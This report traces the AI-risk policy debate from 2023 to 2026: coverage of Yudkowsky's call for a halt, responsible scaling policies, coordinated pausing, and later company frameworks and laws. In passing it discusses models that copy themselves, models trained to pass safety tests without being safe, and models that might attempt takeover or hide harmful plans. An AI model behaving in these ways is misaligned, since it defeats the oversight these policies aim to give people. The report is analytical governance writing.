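None of these writers quoted a safety researcher who feared the same catastrophe but preferred a different policy, such as testing, auditing or licensing models (see the last column). Vice borrowed the phrase "stochastic parrots" from Timnit Gebru, a researcher who thinks talk of AI minds is mistaken. Bloomberg quoted Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, who said that talk of extinction let companies avoid responsibility for the harm they were already doing. Bhaimiya quoted Altman, who sympathised with people who were very afraid, and Henry Ajder, an AI expert who worried about a race between companies.

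These few accounts were selected because they covered the article, so they cannot establish how common any particular presentation was across all coverage. They show how writers presented Yudkowsky's view, but not what readers believed afterwards. Someone who read the Vice story might have concluded that AI researchers wanted a nuclear war, or that one eccentric did, and only a survey could establish which conclusion was more common.

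### The White House briefing of 30 March

The article came up at a White House press briefing the day after it was published. Near the end of the briefing, which was mostly about other subjects, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as "one thousand of the world's smartest people" wanted. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that Jean-Pierre asked whether he meant the letter released the day before, which was the Future of Life Institute's. She pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the administration's October 2022 set of principles, and to a "comprehensive process" across the government.

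Doocy then cited "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" who said that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre if she would agree "that does not sound good". The transcript records laughter, and Jean-Pierre complimented him on his delivery. He said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She answered that a comprehensive process was in place and said, "We have seen the letter. We understand what their concerns are." When he asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the matter very seriously and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter returned to the detained journalist and apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

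Doocy named neither Yudkowsky nor Time, and did not mention data centres or air raids. He attributed the prediction to a single expert, whereas the original had attributed it to "many researchers". Yudkowsky had written about what would follow from building a superhumanly smart AI, but Doocy presented the danger as coming from AI development in general. Jean-Pierre did not address the expert in her reply. The only letter under discussion was the one Yudkowsky had declined to sign, so she responded to a demand for an indefinite halt by expressing understanding for people who had asked for a six-month pause.

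Press accounts further confused the two. In the Independent story *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…*, Asher (2023) quoted Doocy on MIRI and then immediately reported that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute". Asher credited the pause letter to the Future of Life Institute a few paragraphs later, but by then readers had good reason to think MIRI had written to the president. The question in the subheading was whether the president was as concerned as "some AI experts", in the plural. Asher also dated the briefing to Friday instead of Thursday, as did Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter…*, which covered it as comedy.

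Fox News' written story included what its correspondent had left out, including Yudkowsky's name and his sentence about many researchers. Its reporters asked the National Security Council about a moratorium and had no reply after more than 24 hours. The moderate policies in the story came from senators. Mike Rounds, a leader of the Senate AI Caucus, wanted to hold AI to the ethical and privacy standards that apply elsewhere, and Gary Peters planned a series of hearings. A Fox radio programme then interviewed Yudkowsky at length. Its introduction, Fox News' *Artificial intelligence may be the technology of the future*, described his belief that the world might need a "shooting war" to stop a country that refused to comply.

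### The Statement on AI Risk

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement urging the world to treat possible extinction from AI as "a global priority", along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and the heads of the three leading AI companies at the time: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates also signed, and Bloomberg noted that Yudkowsky did too.

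The Statement deliberately left out any call for a pause, licence, test or treaty. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. The accompanying text explained that experts still found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks. The Statement's brevity allowed people to sign who would have opposed one another on almost any bill. Altman had recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability, Guzman (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'…*. Yudkowsky wanted to end the kind of work that Altman's company did.

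Reporters concentrated on the executives. Some commentators suspected a bid for publicity, or an attempt by big companies to get rules that would keep out smaller ones. Gebru objected to hearing about runaway AI from people who had spent billions building it. Governments responded politely. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the Statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. Jean-Pierre, asked about it at the White House, said that the country had to mitigate the risks of AI before it could seize the opportunities. A serious answer may have been easier to give than in March because the Statement, unlike the article, did not raise the prospect of air raids, though Doocy's theatrical delivery had also made one harder then.

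### How a policy could fill the gap

The signatories had not jointly said what they wanted done about the danger they warned of, and their separate proposals were too long to summarise briefly. Yudkowsky, who had also signed, had a proposal that was short, alarming and already famous. A writer could present it as the whole group's position, either out of haste or to make the signatories easier to attack. In the spring, some of his sympathisers had worried about a similar distortion, in which people would hear a call for an enforced treaty as a call for one country to bomb data centres, because simple messages spread faster than complicated ones.

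If the substitution took place, what people wrote after 30 May should include claims that those who had warned of extinction were proposing a ban or a bombing campaign.

The clearest case came one week later, when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published a nearly 7,000-word essay on its site, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described "true believers" in killer AI, some of them "actual innovators of the technology", who were arguing for restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He did not name Yudkowsky. He also quoted a definition of millenarianism, the belief that some great event is about to transform the world, and inserted the doomers' supposed methods in brackets: AI bans, airstrikes and "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". He called AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "paid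 to be doomers".

Andreessen's range of policies allowed that some believers did not want airstrikes, but the mildest policy he listed was a ban on AI development. He left out evaluations, audits and reporting rules, which most of the people he was describing would have put first. Elsewhere in the essay, he described regulation as something self-interested companies wanted as protection from competition. His account therefore left hardly any room for researchers who sincerely wanted models tested.

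Andreessen's firm invested in many AI start-ups, so he had a commercial reason to make restriction look absurd. He was also writing with legislators in mind. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'…*, reported that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. The essay shows one influential opponent attributing a single man's demand to a whole profession. It does not show that the Statement's omission of policy led him to do so, because the passage does not mention the Statement and he could have written the same thing from the Time article and the pause letter alone. Not all coverage of the essay repeated the charge. Guzman's report omitted the airstrikes and mentioned Altman's licensing proposal, which gave Fortune's readers a more accurate idea of what at least one signatory wanted.

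Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, distinguished between the proposals. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) listed the letter calling for a six-month pause, then "one prominent AI ethicist" who had gone further, then others who wanted regulators to approve the largest models in advance. Thierer rejected global bans because he thought most countries would never agree to them, and recommended constant communication between governments, informal norms and professional standards. He attributed the further demand only to the ethicist, Yudkowsky, whom he named in a footnote, but he exaggerated it. He wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested airstrikes "potentially even with nuclear weapons", more than two months after Yudkowsky had clarified that he meant conventional ones.

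Bloomberg's July article also kept the signatories separate from Yudkowsky. It said that concern had spread to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and that even some of Yudkowsky's allies did not fully accept his predictions. Yet its headline was about doomsday scenarios gaining traction, and it used Yudkowsky, the industry's most extreme pessimist, to introduce a story about everyone else. It mentioned calls for regulation and for a pause without saying which signatories supported them.

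Legislators seem to have been focused on other issues. *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense…*, Gorrell's piece for Pirate Wires, covered a US Senate hearing. The letter in the title was the six-month letter, and much of the hearing was about China, the use of AI in cybersecurity and how America could attract and keep the best AI talent. At another hearing that summer, Senator Richard Blumenthal described the public's fear without linking it to a policy. He said that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that people were gripped by the science-fiction image of a device out of control.

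Yudkowsky came up in the House of Lords on 24 July. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reproduces a five-minute speech by Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer who had signed the Statement. Fairfax read the Statement out and compared its signatories to people shouting "Fire!". He then called for measures it had not included: regular risk assessments, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), outside audits, public consultation, monitoring after release, incident reports and redress. He mentioned Yudkowsky once, as someone who thought it was already too late and that humanity could only "die with dignity". He did not mention the worldwide ban or the airstrikes. He found hope in the voluntary commitments that large technology companies had just made to the White House, and in the appointment of Ian Hogarth to lead the British government's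 new AI taskforce. One speech cannot show how politicians generally used the article.

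## 2023: evaluations, scaling policies and the dispute over pausing

Yudkowsky wanted to stop all large training runs because he thought nobody could tell in advance which one would be fatal. Other researchers spent 2023 working on ways to identify dangerous models. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to ARC Evals (now METR), then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team tested the model for dangerous abilities such as acquiring resources and copying itself, and also tested Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2. *Coordinated Pausing* reports that the team concluded the versions it tested were not dangerous in these ways.

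Nobody had settled what a developer should do if a later model failed these tests. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed a regulatory regime in which such tests would inform a broader assessment of each model's risks. Anthropic adopted the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September, and METR published a general design for such policies a week later. At the end of the month, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way for all the leading developers to stop together. Each plan would let development continue until a test gave a reason to stop it. People who wanted to stop first and work out the tests afterwards objected, and by October the two groups were arguing in public.

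### How a responsible scaling policy works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a five-part policy in which the developer states which observed capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it needs to contain them, and how it will test for early signs of them. The developer also states whether it will pause if the protections are not ready, and how outsiders can check that it is keeping these commitments.

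METR hoped to attract both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would halt only where dangerous capabilities appeared, so the two groups did not have to agree beforehand on how large the danger was. An AI that could cause human extinction or automate AI research might need protections that depend on major scientific advances, and METR suggested that a company could commit to pausing indefinitely until it had those protections.

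### Biological weapons under Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. It set out first to measure whether models could help people make biological weapons. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its newest model, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. Models at that level might provide information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice.

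A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks alone. Anthropic excluded other companies' models from the comparison, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival. Refusals to answer did not count in a model's favour, because someone who stole the model could cheaply train them away. Anthropic would therefore judge a model by what it could do after extra training costing less than 1% of the original run.

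For biological weapons, Anthropic described this threshold in words but gave no number. It still had to work out with biosecurity experts who might attempt which attacks, what help would make an attack significantly more likely, and which test results would show that a model could give that help. For autonomous replication, it set a provisional threshold of success on half of a set of tasks.

Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computation. The tests could begin with simple multiple-choice questions and go on to harder ones only if the model did well. Testers also had to check that a model was not failing only because it refused to help.

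Because a model could become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, for example, the test should trigger from 100 units upwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below 100 units, finds nothing, and tests it again after a fourfold increase, just below 400. The second test triggers at about two-thirds of the dangerous level, which leaves room for training to continue while the testers work. But if the test is less sensitive than its designers believe and the true margin is only threefold, it triggers from 200 units. A model that passes just below 200 is then not tested again until just below 800, well past the danger point. The margin has to be larger than the interval between tests, and in 2023 nobody had a proven way to measure the margin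 for biological weapons.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to define ASL-4 and the tests for it. It also had to make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could not do so without significant expense. Before anyone used the model, even inside the company, world-class experts had to spend at least dozens of hours on each subject trying and failing to get seriously useful help causing a catastrophe. The company would monitor automatically for misuse and keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. It might give vetted researchers access to dangerous biological knowledge they needed for work such as cancer research.

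If a test triggered and the security measures were ready, Anthropic could switch them on and continue training. If they were not, it had to pause and investigate. What happened next depended on the findings:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to ASL-3, Anthropic would write better tests, update the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place.
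- If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.
- If customers were already using a model that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and look for urgent risks to existing ones.

Anthropic's policy allowed it to build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not with poor security, and it forbade releasing such a model if experts could still misuse it. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. However, it ran most of the tests itself, and its board could amend the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly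 that global catastrophe was imminent. The policy had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### Pausing together

A company that stops alone may fall behind while its rivals build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett's scheme addresses this risk in five steps. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. During the pause, the failed model's developer contains it, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

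Besides pausing training, developers would stop releasing similar models, restrict access to those already on the market, and withhold related research. *Coordinated Pausing* leaves open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. It favours a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but a threshold set too high would miss the models the scheme is meant to catch. The paper cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

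| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | Contract penalties | The developers jointly |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor, under contract | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator with power to fine | The regulator |

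Alaga and Schuett thought that a mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, though they eventually wanted a legal requirement. Competition law was the most awkward obstacle. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and American courts might not accept public safety as a defence. Companies could reduce the legal risk by making separate promises without discussing them, or by letting the auditor pass on news of a failed test.

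The scheme also had practical difficulties. A company could break its contract and pay the damages if a new model was profitable enough. It could train a model to pass the tests without making it safe, or release a different version from the one the auditor had examined, as had already happened with GPT-4. A leading developer might fake a test failure in order to hold back its competitors, and one that was behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. Alaga and Schuett considered these problems manageable, and they doubted that a pause would last long enough for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully. They acknowledged having no empirical evidence of the scheme's benefits, because nobody had tried it.

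### The case for scaling policies

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had spent months encouraging companies to adopt scaling policies when people began asking him whether he favoured a pause. He answered on 27 October 2023 in *We're not ready*. He opened by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

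Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon while staying on roughly their current path. He saw a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years. He thought good enough security could take years to build, and that even decades might not be enough for alignment, which needed scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict.

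If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements in AI, production of the most useful chips for large training runs, and new algorithms. Developers would have moved forward a little whenever they could show that the next step carried negligible risk, then stopped again. He thought it plausible that this should go on for decades. He had not held this view a few years earlier, but by 2023 he thought that researchers could already learn a great deal from existing models, and that a modest increase in scale might produce a catastrophic one. He also thought someone could steal a model that seemed safe and later make it more dangerous.

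His doubts were about the pauses governments might actually impose. He guessed that an American law against training runs larger than the current ones would be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chips. He guessed that an unevenly enforced executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either guess.

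Scaling policies appealed to him as a compromise. People who thought the risk was remote, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people who cared most about staying ahead of other countries could all agree that some test results would justify stopping, and then argue about which ones. He also expected the first rules to be badly designed, and companies could revise theirs faster than legislatures could revise a law. He did not think the policies were enough, and he wanted regulation stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves.

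One reader wondered how far Karnofsky's conflict of interest explained why he favoured scaling policies after writing so much that supported a pause. The question is fair, since his preferred policy let Anthropic continue its work. The pause he described would have stopped both companies in which he had an interest, so the conflict bears mainly on his judgement that such a pause was unachievable.

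Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind scaling policies, reached a similar position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that pausing immediately would be the safest course in an ideal world. But he thought the current risk was low enough that a company could defensibly continue development if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to danger. He thought very good policies, carried out effectively, might cut the risk tenfold.

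A commenter called Christiano's tenfold figure "wild" and estimated that even a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, because alignment might be too hard to solve in the few years a pause was likely to last. Christiano replied that very good policies would require a much longer pause if alignment proved that hard, and that his figure assumed international regulation. His estimate therefore applied to binding rules that did not exist, and it provides little evidence about the value of Anthropic's voluntary policy.

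Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, had helped to draft its scaling policy and had earlier worked at MIRI. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into scaling policies. He sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop but thought it unrealistic. He argued that companies and governments would more readily give up profits from future models than profits they were already making, and that governments often turned voluntary standards into law once most of an industry had accepted them.

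Hubinger wrote that nobody was really advocating the six-month pause, and a reader replied in its defense. The reader could not rule out a 1% chance of extinction with each tenfold increase in compute, which meant 80 million deaths in expectation. Another participant asked when the pause would end. The reader agreed that the conditions might look much like a scaling policy, but wanted training to stop until there were policies that most countries accepted. This exchange comes close to the central disagreement, since both sides could accept the same test for resuming work and still disagree about whether companies should keep building while the test was being developed.

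### Objections to the policies

Critics thought the word "responsible" gave companies permission to race. Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards with European and international bodies, wanted to call the policies "voluntary safety commitments" instead. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023) argued that, before anyone had run a test, the existing name already ruled out the option of not scaling. Christiano partly agreed. He wrote that a private company that imposed a 1% risk of extinction on the world was hardly responsible, though he cared more about the content of the policies than their name.

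Campos objected more strongly to what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a company might continue past its own limits if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. Campos pointed out that every AI company considers itself one of the good ones. As a safeguard, METR proposed that the company be required to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Campos doubted that this would deter anyone, because a company would need the clause only if the government was already failing to act. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted a weaker version.

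Campos also criticized the thresholds in scaling policies. He noted that nuclear regulators set limits as probabilities, such as one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation, whereas scaling policies listed capabilities without stating how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world, which might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. METR had suggested a threshold for biological weapons: an AI that made most people with a life-sciences degree as effective as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of those people reached that level. When he asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers about ASL-3 systems, several put the annual chance of one causing extinction above 1%, and the highest answer was 5%. These were informal guesses, but anyone who believed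 them would have considered Anthropic's safeguards far too weak.

Christiano accepted that Anthropic's tests were "extremely rough and preliminary" and wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy, but he still thought it well over 90% likely that the tests would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. One reader of Campos's essay considered the comparison with risk management irrelevant. The reader wrote that everyone agreed the policies were insufficient, and that the question was whether adopting them would make stronger regulation easier later. The reader thought it would, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators chances to act. Campos feared that there would not be time, and that politicians would choose the weakest version because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress.

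Readers of Hubinger's LessWrong essay *RSPs are pauses done right* pointed out that tests look only for dangers somebody has thought of. Hubinger believed researchers could already test well whether a model could do something harmful if it tried, but not whether it would try. If a model might be able to take over, he wanted its developers to prove that they understood its inner workings well enough to notice anything wrong, and to stop until they could. A critic replied that even tests of what a model could do were less reliable than he claimed, because users might later discover better ways to draw out its abilities. In early 2025, another reader judged that the essay's title might be roughly right for policies enforced by international regulation, but was wrong for voluntary ones.

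### Would a pause backfire?

The Effective Altruism Forum had held a debate on pausing in September, a month before most of these exchanges. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Like the LessWrong commenter who had opposed Yudkowsky's ban, she thought that alignment researchers depend on feedback and that a pause would restrict them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and she thought their theories from that period had mostly failed. Karnofsky, however, believed that existing models could still teach researchers a huge amount, as he wrote in his essay.

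Belrose was optimistic about alignment because developers can inspect and change every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts them all at once and favours simple solutions, so she expected it to remove a secret plan to harm people, which would not improve the network's score. But developers can read the numbers in a network without understanding them, and Hubinger's plan depended on a science of interpreting models that did not yet exist.

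Her next argument concerned chips. Most proposals for a pause did not cover research on hardware, and the computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.5 years. After a pause of *t* years, developers could therefore buy

2^(*t*/2.5)

times as much computing power for the same money. That is 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If the pause ended suddenly, AI could improve so fast that nobody would have time to correct mistakes. The same formula gives an increase of only about 15% after six months, so the argument counts heavily against a long pause that ignores chips and hardly at all against the one in the open letter. Karnofsky's ideal pause included chip production for this sort of reason, though one of his readers thought the public would reject a measure that effectively dismantled companies such as Nvidia.

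Belrose also expected research to move to countries with looser rules. Christiano shared some of this concern and thought a pause in the West alone would have ambiguous effects. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, backed a pause on large training runs through a multilateral agreement, which would address the problem if enough countries joined. Belrose thought too few would join, because each would gain so much by staying out. She opposed a global pause even if enough did, because a body powerful enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. She listed war against countries outside the pause among the likely consequences and quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes to illustrate it. She was thus using his proposal to argue against pauses in general, including those whose supporters had never mentioned force.

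Some participants replied that a pause could be a stop-gap while governments negotiated something better. Belrose answered that campaigners could not assume the negotiations would succeed. In *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, Thomas Larsen (2023) did not call for a pause at the time. He thought one would help only if governments used it to build institutions that would still reduce the risk after the pause ended.

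### The accusation of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, published on 24 October, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) accused much of the AI safety community of deceiving the public. They had met many people who privately thought progress towards AGI should stop but publicly supported milder measures because a halt seemed politically impossible. Leahy and Alfour held that concealing a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive. They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence", and wrote that companies were using scaling policies to make the race look safe.

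Christiano published his essay the same day, having written it the week before. In a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, he denied ever having hidden his views and said he often told people that a later, slower and coordinated approach would be less risky. Other critics objected to the definition of lying. One wrote that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, provided they do not deny wanting $20. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and in the companies' safety teams believed that all progress should stop. Leahy and Alfour had offered no names or numbers, and if those people simply disagreed with them, they were not hiding their views.

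The accusation had more force against company leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, implied on a podcast that he put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, but a participant in the discussion noted that he had not given the US Senate any such estimate. On 6 October he called an indefinite or fixed-term pause an "extreme position" that made little sense to him, although he had some sympathy with the fear behind it. Two of the best-known advocates of scaling policies would have preferred a global pause if they could have had one, which his remark did not convey.

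On 26 October METR revised its page after readers worried that it seemed to present scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. Karnofsky's essay appeared the next day.

These statements complicate any count of who held the incremental position. Karnofsky and Christiano held it, judged by what they worked for in 2023, but both would have said that a global, well-enforced pause would make the world safer. Neither endorsed Yudkowsky's plan for enforcing one. Leahy and Alfour's complaint is also evidence about outside opinion, though only from their own meetings. They wrote that people had repeatedly told them that they were "a minority voice" and that most of the safety community did not want to stop. Evidently, at least some of the politicians, investors and business people they dealt with did not see the call for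 a shutdown as the field's view.

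## 2024 to 2026: company commitments, new laws and withdrawn promises

At the end of October 2023, Anthropic was the only AI company with a responsible scaling policy. Supporters expected other developers to adopt similar policies and governments to turn them into law, and within about two years that had largely happened. Critics expected companies to loosen their promises once keeping them became expensive, and that also happened. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development. Six months later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that a new model had reached the level at which its own promise to halt applied, so it had to decide what that promise meant.

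### What companies promised and what laws require

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. On paper, companies in North America, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia had accepted a conditional pause. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody was responsible for checking them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, so at least eight of the twenty signatories are not among them.

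OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it. A group of company leaders recommends what to do, top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

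Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under the framework, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if a model set off an early warning before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 revision, Google said only that its response might involve a hold. Google also wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

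In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic asked legislators to focus on punishing companies after a catastrophe rather than enforcing safety rules before one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that clause before she signed the bill in December. The act takes effect in January 2027.

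| Instrument | What a developer must do | Who checks | Penalty | Can it require a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish a framework with risk thresholds | Nobody in particular | None | Yes, by the company's own promise |
| OpenAI's framework | Test models; add safeguards at "High" and "Critical" | Company leaders; a board committee | None | Yes, at "Critical", until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
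| Google DeepMind's framework | Test for dangerous capability levels; plan a response | Company review bodies | None | A hold is one possible response |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; report on models and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can take a model off the EU market; signatories of the code also promise not to develop a model with unacceptable risks |
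| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | The state's emergency office receives reports; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation | Only if the company's own framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Only if the company's own framework does |

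The European rules are the strictest of these. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and developers can use the code of practice of July 2025 to show that they meet the act's requirements. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can question their judgement, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines. The Commission can remove a model only from the EU market, and it cannot directly order a company in San Francisco to end a training run.

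Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its published framework, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have some incentive to promise little. The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. The European maximum for a company with $500 million in revenue is fifteen times as high, and the gap widens for bigger companies.

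### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Before Anthropic rewrote its tiers, they had affected how it released models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The protections were ready, so Anthropic did not have to choose between stopping and breaking its promise.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. When it announced the original version in 2023, it wrote that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that sentence and reports that Anthropic dropped the commitment. Time reported that Anthropic instead promised to delay development if its leaders believed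 both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If it is in second place, it can continue even when it considers the risk significant. Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

The company's main reason was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

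Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, but its first policy did not let it use a rival's dangerous model to excuse its own, except in an extreme emergency. By 2026 it was treating ordinary competition as a sufficient reason to continue. This reasoning has some merit, since loosely enforced pauses could leave the work to less careful developers, as Karnofsky had worried in 2023.

Amodei gave another reason in a footnote to an essay that June. Anthropic had repeatedly found that minor requirements took up most of its compliance work, perhaps 95%, while some of the largest risks were not on its list. That is a good argument against long checklists written years in advance, but it hardly applies to a general promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate, because such a promise doesn't need a detailed list.

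Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. He still thought it more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later or change the policy just before a release. He also agreed with another commentator that Anthropic had "stopped pretending" to have limits at which it would pause alone. If so, the promise had not meant much before February either.

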